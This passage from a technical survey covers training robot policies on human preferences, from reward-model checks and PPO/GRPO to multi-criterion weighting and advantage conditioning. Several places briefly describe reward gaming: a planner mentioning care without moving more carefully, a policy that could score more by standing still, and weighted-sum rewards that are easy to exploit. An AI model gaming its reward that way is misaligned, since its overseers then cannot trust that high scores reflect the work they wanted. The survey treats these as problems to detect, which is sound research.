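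- **Collect enough judgements.** With 100 pairs and an accuracy of 75%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points. Holding out a fifth of FPL's toast data would leave about 57 judgements on hygiene and a margin of 11 points.
- **Ask a second person about the same pairs.** If two people agree only 80% of the time, 78% is a very good result for a model.

### New criteria and new wording

To test a criterion that the model has not seen, researchers should remove an entire topic from the training data. Removing "speed" while leaving "fast" and "efficient" would mainly test synonyms. After training, they can compare the model's accuracy on pairs judged by the missing topic with its accuracy on the same pairs when given an unrelated criterion. If the two are similar, the model probably isn't using the text. They can also check that reversing the criterion reverses the preference, so that a rollout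 that wins on "moves quickly" loses on "moves slowly".

A reward model's score for a video should stay the same when the instruction is reworded without changing the task. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,390 real-robot rollouts and 21,673 paraphrases of their instructions, or about nine per rollout. Some paraphrases change individual words, some change the grammar and others switch between describing the action and describing the goal. Many VLMs gave substantially different progress scores for the same video, and sometimes a paraphrase changed the judgement from failure to success. The problem grew as the wording moved further from the original, and neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced it. Reward models trained on robot rollouts were much more stable, which is a good reason to start from one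 of them instead of a general-purpose VLM.

How much this instability matters depends on how the score is used. Suppose two rollouts score 4 and 2 for "hygiene" but 3 and 1 for "cleanliness". The order and gap are the same, so a policy trained with either word would learn the same preference. If they instead score 2 and 3 for "cleanliness", training with each word would favour a different rollout. Even a constant shift is harmful if the system ends an episode at a score threshold, because the robot may stop early with one wording and never with another.

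Jeung and colleagues tested task instructions, but the same method would work for FPL's criteria. For each criterion, researchers could write several paraphrases, score all held-out rollouts with each one, and count how many pairs of rollouts change order. If many do, they could add the paraphrases to the training data. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that training a language reward model to give paraphrases similar scores also made it more robust to other changes in its input.

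### When scores and comparisons disagree

A VLM may give rollout A a higher score than rollout B, then choose B when asked to compare them. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini score and compare robot videos, as well as answers to questions about the videos. In 20% of the pairs, it chose the one it scored lower. A reward model trained on both the scores and the choices would receive contradictory labels for those pairs.

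The correction treats the comparisons as right and changes the scores as little as possible to fit them. Suppose the comparisons rank four rollouts, from worst to best, as A, B, C and D, but their scores are 1, 3, 2 and 5. B scores higher than C, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.5, which rounds to 3. The corrected scores are 1, 3, 3 and 5. This removes the contradiction but leaves B and C tied, even though C ranked higher in the comparisons.

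Wang and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on the corrected data. Its scores and comparisons were consistent 72% of the time, compared with 65% for the same model trained on uncorrected data, 68% for GPT-5 mini and 57% for RoboReward's model of the same size. A model can be consistently wrong, though, and the correction improved performance across the main tests by less than one point.

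Some evidence supports trusting the comparisons more than the scores. On 1,000 test items rated by people, the new model's comparisons correlated with the human ratings at 0.55 and its scores at 0.42. RoboReward showed a similar gap (0.49 and 0.38). Two successful rollouts would also often receive the same score out of five on criteria such as care or smoothness.

### The case for recording bad behaviour

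Tian and colleagues argue that reward models give scores that are too high because their training data contains too few bad rollouts. Robot datasets consist mostly of expert demonstrations, partly because failures take time and can break things, and partly because researchers discard them. In such data, a robot that approaches the goal nearly always does so acceptably, so a model can learn to reward the approach without penalizing a collision on the way. In one example, a robot pouring nuts onto a plate spills some outside it, but two of the three reward models keep raising their scores.

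Artificial failures don't fully solve the problem. When Lee and colleagues trained RoboReward's smaller model without relabelled or shortened videos, its average error on the full test set rose from 0.85 to 1.45, but most of that test set was built with the same two techniques. On RoboArena's real rollouts, the error was 0.80 without the artificial failures and 0.81 with them. Training on artificial failures taught the model to recognise the wrong task or an unfinished one, but apparently didn't help it recognise other ways that real attempts go wrong.

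Tian and colleagues also answer several objections. VLMs have already been trained on many internet videos of accidents, but those videos don't show which robot behaviours people would penalise. Cameras can't measure force or touch, but the human evaluators noticed the faults from video alone. This reply is weaker for gentleness, which people may also struggle to judge on a screen. Reward models could report their uncertainty, but without examples of bad behaviour, nobody can measure how often a model rates it as good. Formal rules, such as "the gripper never touches the bowl", avoid learned rewards, but somebody has to write them and detect when the robot breaks them.

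The cheapest step is to keep the failures that robots already produce during testing. For collecting more, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, compared four sources on five tasks with a real arm:

| Source | How it works | Cost | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided robot | An operator moves the arm through a planned failure, resets the objects and replays the movement for the cameras | Highest | Covers only failures the operator thinks of |
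| Policy rollouts | The starting policy attempts the task | About half as much | Nobody controls which failures occur |
| Human video | A person acts out the failure by hand | Low, no robot needed | A hand doesn't look or move like a gripper |
| Simulation | A program alters a successful demonstration, for example by releasing the object too early | Very low once the scene is built | Images and physics differ from reality |

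People labelled the real videos from 0 to 1 according to how much of the task was done. In simulation, a program awarded 0.2 for each of five milestones reached in order, such as touching, grasping and lifting the object.

The researchers used each source to adapt Robometer and then trained policies on three of the tasks. Policies trained with the original Robometer succeeded 40% of the time on average, and those trained with the adapted versions succeeded 60% to 73% of the time. Guided failures gave the best average, but the sources that took less effort to collect came close. These gains required only five or ten rollouts per task. After adaptation on twenty policy rollouts per task, Robometer ranked new rollouts less accurately than before, though this may be because the researchers also trained it for longer. People still labelled each episode as a success or failure during policy training,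 so the policies did not rely on the reward model alone.

For preferences about how a robot does a task, the most useful bad rollouts are ones that still complete it. If the robot drops the toast, the model can learn to penalise the failure without learning anything about hygiene. Guiding the arm by hand seems a good way to collect hygiene examples, because the operator can deliver the toast once with the spatula and once with the gripper fingers while keeping everything else the same. Videos of people would be confusing for hygiene, since a person's hand is always near the food. Speed and the height from which a plate falls are easy to vary in simulation, which is also the safest way to produce rollouts where the arm swings a knife towards someone. Annotators would then need to compare the rollouts on each criterion, because a label that measures only how much of the task was completed would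 give both the good and bad versions the full score of 1.

### Whether better test results lead to better policies

Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained with it. They used three simulated tasks and compared versions of a model from different stages of its training, so some were much worse than others. On the real arm, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found that policy success had a correlation of only 0.40 with accuracy at ranking rollouts and 0.24 with accuracy at detecting success. They tested 15 combinations of reward model and task, too few to rule out either no relationship or a fairly strong one. Most of their reward models were also reasonably good, and small differences in accuracy are less likely to affect the policy than large ones.

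The tests did identify the worst reward. On a cup-stacking task, the original Robometer estimated about 50% progress before the robot had moved any cups, apparently because some were already stacked. Training with this reward reduced the policy's success from 45% to 5%. Scoring a few videos in which the robot does nothing would have revealed the problem in minutes. For criteria such as hygiene and care, doing nothing may deserve a high score, so the equivalent check is whether the policy could get more reward by standing still than by finishing the task.

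## Post-training by policy-gradient reinforcement learning

Once a reward model has passed such tests, researchers can train a policy against it. The direct way is to let the policy produce several outputs, score them with the reward model, and raise the probability of the better ones. Policy-gradient algorithms do this by following the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)\,A(o_t,a_t)\Big],$$

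where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $J$ for its expected return. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The formula needs only the scores and the policy's own probabilities, so nobody has to calculate how a motor command makes a plate fall.

### PPO and GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which dates from 2017, repeats the following steps:

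1. The current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, attempts the task many times. The system stores each observation, each action and the probability the policy gave to that action.
2. The reward model scores the rollouts, ideally moment by moment.
3. A second network, the critic, estimates $V(o)$, the reward still to come from a situation $o$. The difference between what happened and what the critic expected gives the advantage. Looking one step ahead, this is $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. PPO usually adds up these differences over later steps too, with shrinking weights.
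4. The algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid o_t)}.$$

5. It discards the rollouts and collects new ones with the updated policy.

For step 3, suppose the critic predicts a total future reward of 5 when the robot is holding a plate. The robot lowers the plate gently, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a state where the critic predicts 4.8 more. Without discounting, the advantage is 1 + 4.8 − 5 = 0.8, which is positive, so training makes this movement more likely.

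The clip in step 4 limits how much one round can change the policy. If the old policy made the gentle movement 10% of the time and $\epsilon$ is 0.2, raising the probability above 12% does not increase the objective. But these changes compound, so twenty rounds that each raise a probability by a fifth would take it from 2% to 77%. The KL penalty limits this total drift because it compares the policy with the one from before post-training rather than the one from the previous round.

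Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which developers first used on language models, does without the critic. It samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same input and compares them with each other. If their rewards are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of output $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

GRPO then maximises the same clipped expression, averaged over the group, minus $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$.

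The group is several answers to one question for a chatbot, and several rollouts from the same starting arrangement for a robot. A simulator can restore that arrangement instantly, but a person has to lay it out again by hand. In the simplest version, every action in a rollout gets the same advantage, so if the robot places the first plate gently and drops the second, both movements become more likely or less likely together. *TGRPO* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining an advantage for the whole rollout with one for each step.

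### A worked example with two criteria

A reward model like FPL's gives each rollout one score per criterion, while PPO and GRPO need a single number. The usual solution is a weighted sum. Suppose the robot sets the table four times from the same start, and the reward model scores speed and care:

| Rollout | Speed | Care | Advantage, equal weights | Advantage, speed 0.8 and care 0.2 | Advantage, speed 0.2 and care 0.8 |
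|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: quick, drops the plates | 2 | −2 | 0 | 1.09 | −1.09 |
| B: slow, very gentle | −2 | 2 | 0 | −1.09 | 1.09 |
| C: fairly quick, fairly gentle | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| D: fairly slow, fairly rough | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | −0.91 | −0.91 |

With weights of 0.5 each, the totals are 0, 0, 1 and −1. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so C gets an advantage of 1.41. If speed has a weight of 0.8, the totals become 1.2, −1.2, 1 and −1, and training reinforces A the most, although A drops the plates. If care has a weight of 0.8 instead, training reinforces B the most. A's advantage is positive when the weight on speed is above 0.5, and it exceeds C's when that weight is above 0.75.

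With equal weights, A and B have no influence on the policy, even though they are very different. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, shows that GRPO cannot distinguish outputs whose weighted totals are equal, for any number of rewards.

The nominal weights can also differ from each score's actual influence on training. Suppose the reward model spreads its care scores only a tenth as widely, at −0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. With equal weights, the advantages become 1.21, −1.21, 0.74 and −0.74, so training favours the rollout that drops the plates, even though nobody chose to prioritise speed. *Decomposer* (2026), which applies GRPO to sheet music, warns of the same effect.

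*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes normalising each criterion within the group before adding them up. In the example, this restores advantages of 0, 0, 1.41 and −1.41. A and B stay at 0 because their strengths and weaknesses still cancel out exactly. Language models trained this way consistently did better than those trained with ordinary GRPO in tests on tool use, mathematics and programming. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for a robot.

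Normalising within a group can enlarge noise, as standardising FPL's scores can. Four rollouts that score 1.00, 1.00, 1.01 and 0.99 get advantages of 0, 0, 1.41 and −1.41, although their scores differ by at most 0.02. Normalising each criterion separately makes such cases more likely. Not dividing by the standard deviation would avoid the problem, but in Liu and colleagues' tool-use test, models trained without this division failed to learn the required output format.

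Even correct scaling doesn't guarantee that the policy will prioritise objectives according to their weights. Liu and colleagues found that a model often concentrates on whichever objective is easiest to improve, almost regardless of its weight. They suggest making the easy reward conditional on the hard one. For example, the robot could receive its speed score if its care score exceeds a threshold, and zero for speed otherwise. No amount of speed then compensates for a broken plate, a priority that no weighted sum can express. The threshold needs checking against people's judgements, since a learned score has no natural zero. If a robot starts out so rough that no rollout passes the threshold, it also gets no signal about speed.

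In *Large Reward Models*, Wu and colleagues trained a VLA with the sum of three rewards, for comparison, progress and completion. It succeeded 55.3% of the time, compared with 55.6% before this training and 56.6% to 58.9% when trained with only one of the rewards. The differences are small, and each result comes from a single training run. Still, the three rewards all concern the same goal, though on different scales, so criteria that conflict are unlikely to be easier to combine.

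### Training a planner on its text

A VLM that writes plans is easier to train with policy gradients, because its token probabilities are available and GRPO can sample many plans for one photograph. Choosing what to score is harder than choosing which model to train.

Researchers can score the planner's text plan directly, which is fast and safe because no robot moves. But the score then reflects how good the plan sounds. "Gently place the small plate on the left" may earn a high score for care even if the word "gently" has no effect on the action model, or if the left side of the table is out of reach. Training on such scores can teach the planner to mention care without changing the robot's movements. The scores also miss anything visible only during the attempt, such as the tablecloth catching on the gripper.

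Alternatively, researchers can have the robot carry out each plan and score the rollout. That measures what people care about, but the score also depends on how well the action model happens to execute the plan on that attempt. Suppose a good plan leads to a satisfactory result 70% of the time and a mediocre one does so 50% of the time. With one attempt each, the good plan looks better only 35% of the time, the mediocre plan looks better 15% of the time, and they tie the other 50%. Several attempts per plan would fix this, but would require several times as many rollouts. If the planner only chooses among a few existing behaviours, a compromise that needs fewer rollouts is to record each behaviour several times in typical situations, score the recordings once and reuse the averages.

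*Robot-R1* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a seven-billion-parameter VLM, only on its text answers to about 7,500 multiple-choice questions made from simulated demonstrations. In one type of question, the model sees the scene and chooses where the gripper should go next. The right answer is where it went in the demonstration, and the three wrong ones are random positions. Other questions ask for the gripper's current position or the direction of its next movement. The model reasons in writing before it answers, and is rewarded for using the required format and for picking exactly the right option. Training uses GRPO with a KL penalty and five samples per question.

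This improved the model's reasoning about movement and space. On a benchmark of open questions that GPT-4o graded from 0 to 3, its average score rose from 0.58 to 0.76 for movement and from 1.40 to 1.51 for spatial reasoning. On simulated manipulation tasks, where the model had to output actions, its success rate rose from 8.9% to 11.7%, while two versions trained to imitate answers failed every task.

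The planning results are less encouraging. The score fell from 1.66 to 1.44, and its average over three training runs was 1.57. These scores are hard to interpret because GPT-4o's planning grades correlated at only 0.33 with human experts' grades, compared with about 0.9 for the other skills. When several plans are reasonable, written answer keys and automatic graders both work poorly, and preferences matter most in these cases.

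The reward in *Robot-R1* also reflects only the demonstrator's preferences. If the demonstrator always moved the knife last, moving it first counts as a mistake, even if the guests would prefer it. A reward model trained on people's comparisons of plans could replace the answer key without any change to GRPO.

### What planners propose before training

How much such training has to correct depends on what VLMs suggest before it. *VisualActBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,074 short videos of homes, roads and other everyday settings. People had listed 3,733 suitable actions and given each a priority from 0 to 4. The models received only the video, with no instruction such as "tidy the room". A program matched each model's proposals to the human list by similarity of meaning.

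The best of 29 VLMs, GPT-4o, scored 36.7 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and extra actions. The models tended to propose low-priority actions or to react to events, while the annotators more often wanted the robot to prevent problems. Typical failures included proposing to "observe the scene" and focusing on minor details when something dangerous was visible.

These models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. The scoring also counts a sensible suggestion as an error if no annotator wrote it down. Still, the bias towards passive suggestions matters for GRPO, which can only reinforce outputs that the model produces. If none of the sampled plans moves the knife away from the guest, they all earn the same low score for safety, and the planner learns nothing about safety from them. Researchers can first train the planner on a few examples of the missing behaviour,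 or mention the criterion in the prompt while sampling.

### Getting action probabilities from a VLA

For a VLA that writes its actions as tokens, policy gradients work almost as they do for a chatbot. In *VLA-RL*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA-7B, which writes seven tokens per action, one for each dimension of the movement. The log-probability of the action is the sum over its tokens:

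$$\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{7} \log \pi_\theta(\text{token}_i \mid o_t, \text{earlier tokens}).$$

An action's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes in each token's probability produce a large change in the action's probability. If every token becomes 5% more likely, the action becomes 41% more likely, well above a 20% clipping limit.

Flow-matching VLAs have no such sum. The steps that turn noise into an action are deterministic, many routes could lead to similar actions, and calculating the exact probability of one is inaccurate when the model uses few steps. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *π_RL*, get around this by adding a little random noise at every refinement step during training. Each step then follows a normal distribution with a known mean and variance, so the probability of the whole sequence $A_0, \dots, A_K$, from pure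 noise to finished action, is easy to compute:

$$\log \pi_\theta(A_0,\dots,A_K \mid o) = \log p(A_0) + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \log \mathcal{N}\big(A_{k+1};\ \mu_\theta(A_k, o),\ \Sigma_k\big).$$

PPO can use this in place of the action's own probability. The first term is the same for the old and new policies, so it cancels in the ratio. A KL penalty is also easy to add. If both policies use the same noise variance, the divergence at each step is the squared distance between their means, divided by twice that variance.

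Chen and colleagues offer two versions. In Flow-Noise, a small network, used only during training, learns how much noise to add. In Flow-SDE, the amount of noise follows a fixed schedule, and a correction to the mean keeps the overall distribution of actions the same as without noise. To save computation, the researchers add noise to only one randomly chosen refinement step per action. Both versions raised success in simulated tasks.

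The correction in Flow-SDE assumes that the model moves from noise to action along straight lines, as it was originally trained to do. As PPO changes the model, this assumption gradually fails. Wang, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Outcome-Balanced PPO and Policy-Induced Flow Rectification for Flow-Based VLA Policies*, measured a growing gap between the actions sampled with noise in training and those produced without noise in use. When the gap exceeds a threshold, their system pauses PPO, has the current policy generate pairs of starting noise and finished action, and retrains it to connect each pair by a straight line before resuming PPO.

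Exploration noise also causes a problem for preferences about how a robot moves. The robot moves less smoothly in training than it will in use, so a reward model that scores smoothness is scoring movements the finished robot won't make. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids this mismatch by evaluating its policy with the noise on, because that policy will keep learning while in use. For a finished product, it would be better to show annotators rollouts without the noise.

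### Slow, risky rollouts

PPO and GRPO need many attempts by the current policy. Wu and colleagues' PPO training took about 768,000 simulated steps. At ten steps per second, that would be about 21 hours of continuous movement on a real arm, not counting the time to put the plates back. *VLAW* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly tested such methods in simulation for this reason, and Torne and colleagues consider PPO too inefficient for real robots.

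Exploration adds a safety problem. Lu and colleagues sampled OpenVLA's actions with extra randomness, and success on one group of tasks fell from 90.2% to 85.8% when they reduced the randomness to the normal level. The policy learned better because it tried unusual movements, which are harmless in a simulator but can be dangerous when a real robot is holding a knife.

PPO may still be worthwhile despite the many new attempts it needs. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier evidence that VLAs trained with PPO cope much better with unfamiliar objects and situations than those that only imitate demonstrations. Methods that reuse old rollouts could reduce the number of new attempts. *Q-VGM* (2026) trains a critic to score actions and uses it to correct the steps by which a flow model refines an action. In simulation, it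 needed fewer new attempts than PPO. Tests on real two-armed robots have covered only the version that learns from recorded data.

Training a policy in simulation and then moving it to a real robot avoids most of the risk. Chen and colleagues report that one of their policies transferred without further training. But for open-ended preferences, the simulator has to reproduce the things people object to, such as crumbs.

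### Delayed reward

Most VLA studies reward the robot only for completing the task. A failure after several hundred steps doesn't show which step was wrong, and if every attempt fails there is nothing to reinforce. Lu and colleagues therefore trained a VLM to supply intermediate rewards. A program produced the training labels by splitting each successful rollout where the gripper opened or closed, finding the moments when the arm nearly stopped, and marking the actions leading up to those moments as good.

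Across 40 simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, Lu and colleagues raised OpenVLA's average success from 76.5% to 81.0% with 48 GPU-hours of training. On one of the four groups of tasks, they also tested parts of the method separately:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA before reinforcement learning | 84.7% |
| Full method | 90.2% |
| Without the intermediate rewards | 85.8% |
| Without training the critic beforehand | 80.0% |
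| With a learning rate ten times higher | 0.2% |

The intermediate rewards account for most of the improvement. PPO can easily damage a working policy, as the last two rows show. An untrained critic gives wrong advantages at first, and the policy ended training worse than it started. When a robot gets worse after training on human preferences, it therefore makes sense to check these settings before blaming the reward model.

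The successful policies also finished sooner as training went on. Nobody measured whether the policies became rougher. The automatic labels reward grasping, releasing and coming to a stop, so a dropped plate would score much like a gently placed one.

FPL's reward model could supply intermediate rewards that do reflect such differences, because it already scores every moment of a rollout on each criterion. With weight $w_l$ on criterion $l$, the reward at moment $t$ would be $\sum_l w_l\, g_\phi(o_{1:t}, l)$. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the weighted score of the whole rollout. PPO would then depend on the model assigning credit at the right moments, which its training doesn't guarantee. GRPO could avoid this by using only the total, but it would need more rollouts to determine which movements affected the score.

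Querying a large reward model also takes time, so Wu and colleagues compared querying it every 5, 10 and 16 steps. For the progress reward, the interval made little difference, with success between 56.8% and 58.9%. For the reward that compares two moments, success dropped from 57.1% to 52.6% at the longest interval, probably because the robot was still collecting reward for a movement it had finished.

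When one policy learns several tasks, the difficult ones contribute little to training because they produce few successes. Wang and colleagues give positive advantages more weight on tasks that the robot usually fails. If it succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 30% on another, the weights are proportional to 0.1 and 0.7, so a success on the harder task counts seven times as much, unless a cap applies. *Z-1* (2026), which uses GRPO on a flow-based VLA in simulated kitchens, instead adjusts the reward for success according to how the task was completed over time. It also retrains the vision-language part of the model, but only on tasks where changing the action part isn't enough. Retraining the vision-language part could also matter for preferences, since a robot that doesn't notice crumbs won't learn to avoid them if only the action part changes.

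### Which links researchers have joined

No published study appears to combine freely named human criteria, a reward model that learns from them, and policy-gradient training of a VLM or VLA. Christiano and colleagues joined human preferences to policy-gradient training in 2017, but with one overall question and small networks in simulation. More recent studies each cover a different part:

- Torne and colleagues cover the named criteria and the reward model, but their policy learns to imitate rollouts labelled with their scores.
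- *CLIFT* connects human preferences to the training of a humanoid VLA, but through one expert's overall judgements and a single score.
- Wu and colleagues connect a learned reward model to PPO on a flow-based VLA, without human preferences.
- Lu and colleagues do the same for a VLA that outputs tokens, with automatic labels.
- Kim and colleagues apply GRPO to a VLM, with an answer key in place of a reward model.
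- *CoRe* (2026) learns a reward from preferences while the policy trains, and updates the scores of old experience whenever the reward changes. A VLM supplies the preferences, and the policy is a small network that reads numerical states from a simulator.

Torne and colleagues left out the policy gradient because of the number of rollouts it needs and because, they argue, a weighted sum of criteria makes the reward easier for a policy to exploit. Neither reason rules out an experiment in simulation, where a policy can make many attempts and people can inspect the results before it runs on a real robot. Researchers could collect named judgements on a VLA's simulated rollouts, train FPL's reward model on them, and then train one copy of the VLA with PPO and another with FPL's own method. Annotators who don't know which copy they are watching could compare the two on every criterion, including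 any that the weighted sum left out.

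## Post-training by conditioning on reward, and without a reward model

Policy gradients need the probabilities of the policy's actions and a fresh set of rollouts for every update. FPL avoids both requirements by improving the policy with supervised training alone:

1. The researchers label every recorded rollout, good or bad, with its scores from the reward model.
2. They train the policy to reproduce the recorded actions, with the scores as an additional input.
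3. When the robot is in use, they ask for high scores.

The result is a reward-conditioned policy. Imitating only the best rollouts would be simpler, but it would discard any information in the failed ones, which are the majority on a hard task.

### Why asking for a high score works

Suppose a policy lowers a plate gently half the time and drops it half the time. Annotators label 80% of the gentle placements and 20% of the drops "positive", so half of all placements are positive. If the policy learns with this label as an input and then receives a request for a positive placement, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each action $a$:

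$$\pi(a\mid o,\text{positive}) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid o)\,\frac{P(\text{positive}\mid o,a)}{P(\text{positive}\mid o)}.$$

For the gentle placement this is 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8, so the robot is now gentle 80% of the time instead of 50%.

Earlier researchers had conditioned smaller policies on reward. Amin and colleagues extended this to a large VLA, $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, with a method called advantage conditioning. The VLA receives the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" before it produces an action. An action counts as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task, or if it comes from a person who took over to correct the robot. If the advantages are accurate, conditioning on "Advantage: positive" gives a policy at least as good as the behaviour in the data.

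The effect can also be amplified. If training sometimes omits the label, the model learns how it would act with and without it, and the robot can then use

$$\hat\pi(a\mid o)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid o)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid o,\text{positive})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid o)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the robot is gentle 80% of the time, as before, and with $\beta = 2$ it is gentle 94% of the time. A larger $\beta$ means a larger change here, but a smaller one in the KL penalty. Amin and colleagues warn that high values of $\beta$ can produce extreme, aggressive movements, so they prefer to adjust the threshold for a positive label.

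They also compared advantage conditioning with two alternatives on the same recorded data for folding T-shirts and shorts. Weighted regression, which imitates all the actions but gives more weight to those with a high advantage, reached a reasonable success rate but made the robot slower. PPO was stable only with very small updates. Both methods completed far fewer folds per hour than advantage conditioning. The test is somewhat unfair to PPO, which is meant to learn from new rollouts, but it matches the situation of a team that can't collect many.

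In another test, a T-shirt counted as folded only if its collar was centred and facing up, and the robot started from a position in which it often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 rollouts each, with no new demonstrations, it succeeded 97% of the time. Advantage conditioning can therefore correct a specific detail of the result, as long as the definition of success includes that detail.

### Several scores in one prompt

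Torne and colleagues replaced the single label with a score for each criterion. They started from π0.5, an open-weight VLA, and trained it to minimise

$$-\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta\big(a_t\mid o_t,\;l_1, z(\tau\mid l_1),\;\dots,\;l_K, z(\tau\mid l_K)\big),$$

where $z(\tau \mid l_k)$ is the standardised score of rollout $\tau$ on criterion $l_k$. The scores are part of the text prompt. One prompt for the toast task starts with the instruction "put the toast in the plate" and then lists five scores: −2.1 for hygiene, −1.5 for "destroying the toast", −0.8 for smoothness, −0.2 for plating and 0.5 for speed. Each appears as a label and a number, such as "hygiene: -2.1".

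These scores describe a rollout that was somewhat faster than average but much less hygienic, perhaps because the gripper touched the toast. To get better behaviour, the user enters higher numbers. For "destroying the toast" and "jerky motion", the user must first check which direction the annotators treated as better.

Asking for a score of 10 on everything is unlikely to work, because no recorded rollout scored that well on every criterion. Criteria can also conflict. If all the fast rollouts were rough, no rollout in the data matches a request for 2.0 on both speed and smoothness. Torne and colleagues acknowledge that users still have to choose suitable values.

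Each score also applies to a whole rollout, so training treats the rollout's good and bad movements alike, as in the simplest version of GRPO. Luck can mislead the policy too. If the toast starts in an easy position, a clumsy movement may still plate it well, and the policy then learns to associate that movement with high scores.

### How well FPL's policies worked

Torne and colleagues report the following success rates on the real robot, with 20 rollouts per method and task:

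| Training method | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the demonstrations | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Also imitating successful rollouts | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Conditioning on one overall score, same number of pairs as FPL | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Conditioning on one overall score, more judgements | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
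| FPL | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The cube task exaggerates FPL's lead. The robot had to put a cube into one of three bowls, and the scores in FPL's prompt identified the right one. The other policies apparently had no input identifying the bowl, and they did about as well as chance. Without this task, FPL still leads by a wide margin, averaging 0.73 against 0.40 for the next best method.

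The rows for one overall score give the most informative comparison, because those policies use the same kind of conditioning as FPL and differ mainly in the judgements. On toast, FPL succeeded in 70% of trials, while the policy trained on a similar number of overall preferences succeeded in 10%. The difference on shorts is less certain, since 0.55 and 0.30 each have a standard error of about 0.1. Torne and colleagues did not ask people to compare the finished policies on each criterion, so these results are better evidence of task completion than of hygiene or smoothness.

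In simulation, another baseline used FPL's reward model but averaged the criteria into one score and trained the policy by weighted regression. On a task that involved placing two objects in the right order without dropping them, it succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 84% for FPL. Most of the gap probably comes from replacing conditioning with weighted regression rather than from averaging the criteria, because a policy conditioned on one overall score reached 79% on the same task, which is within the margin of error of FPL's result. A cleaner test of the value of keeping criteria separate would condition a policy on the average of FPL's scores.

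The strongest evidence for separate criteria in simulation comes from a task in which the robot places a nut on one of two pegs. The 200 demonstrations included fast and slow placements on the left peg, but only slow ones on the right. When asked for speed and the right peg, a combination missing from the demonstrations, FPL's policy succeeded every time and averaged 253 time steps. A policy that imitated the demonstrations averaged 348, and the fastest of the other methods averaged 334.

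The same policy could also place the nut on the left peg, again with 100% success and in 242 steps, so users can change the robot's behaviour by changing the prompt, without retraining. The policies trained on overall preferences reached the left peg 96–97% of the time, presumably when asked for a low score, but took at least 376 steps. With a single score, users can choose the peg but can't separately request speed.

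The two-peg task makes it easy to combine criteria, because moving quickly to the right is much like moving quickly to the left. But a robot that has only used a spatula slowly may not be able to use it fast. The real-robot test of steering was the choice of bowl, which an ordinary instruction could also express. Torne and colleagues report no test in which one real-robot policy switches between styles, such as fast and careful.

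The trained policy is also less open-ended than the reward model, which accepts any phrase. The toast policy has learned only five criteria, so adding "crumbs on the table" to its prompt would probably have little effect. To teach the policy this criterion, researchers would have to score the existing rollouts on it and retrain the policy. They would need no new human judgements if the reward model already scores crumbs accurately.

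### Labels for short stretches of movement

*CLIFT* works with Gemini Robotics On-Device, a VLA that outside developers can fine-tune only by submitting training examples to Google. They cannot see the model's weights or action probabilities or change its loss function, which rules out PPO and weighted regression. They can still add a label to the text of each example, so *CLIFT* uses advantage conditioning.

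Instead of whole rollouts, they labelled chunks, which are short sequences of actions. Each round works as follows:

1. The humanoid robot attempts each task 100 times, and the reward model, which the researchers trained once with the help of 100 human choices, scores every frame.
2. For each chunk, the system searches the other rollouts for moments that look similar to the start of the chunk. It takes at most one moment from each rollout.
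3. It adds up the frame scores over the 1.8 seconds after each of these moments, giving later frames slightly less weight.
4. The chunk is positive if its own total is in the top 30% of this group, and negative otherwise.
5. The researchers submit all labelled chunks together with the original demonstrations, which always count as positive. Google's system then fine-tunes the original model again from the beginning.

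Comparing a chunk with others from similar moments accounts for how hard the situation is. Suppose a plate has slipped in the robot's hand, and the totals in ten similar cases are 2, 3, 5, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 12 and 15. A chunk with a total of 11 is positive because it is a good recovery compared with these. If the robot has a firm grip and similar cases score between 60 and 95, a chunk with a total of 65 is probably negative. Both failed and successful rollouts can therefore contain a mix of positive and negative chunks.

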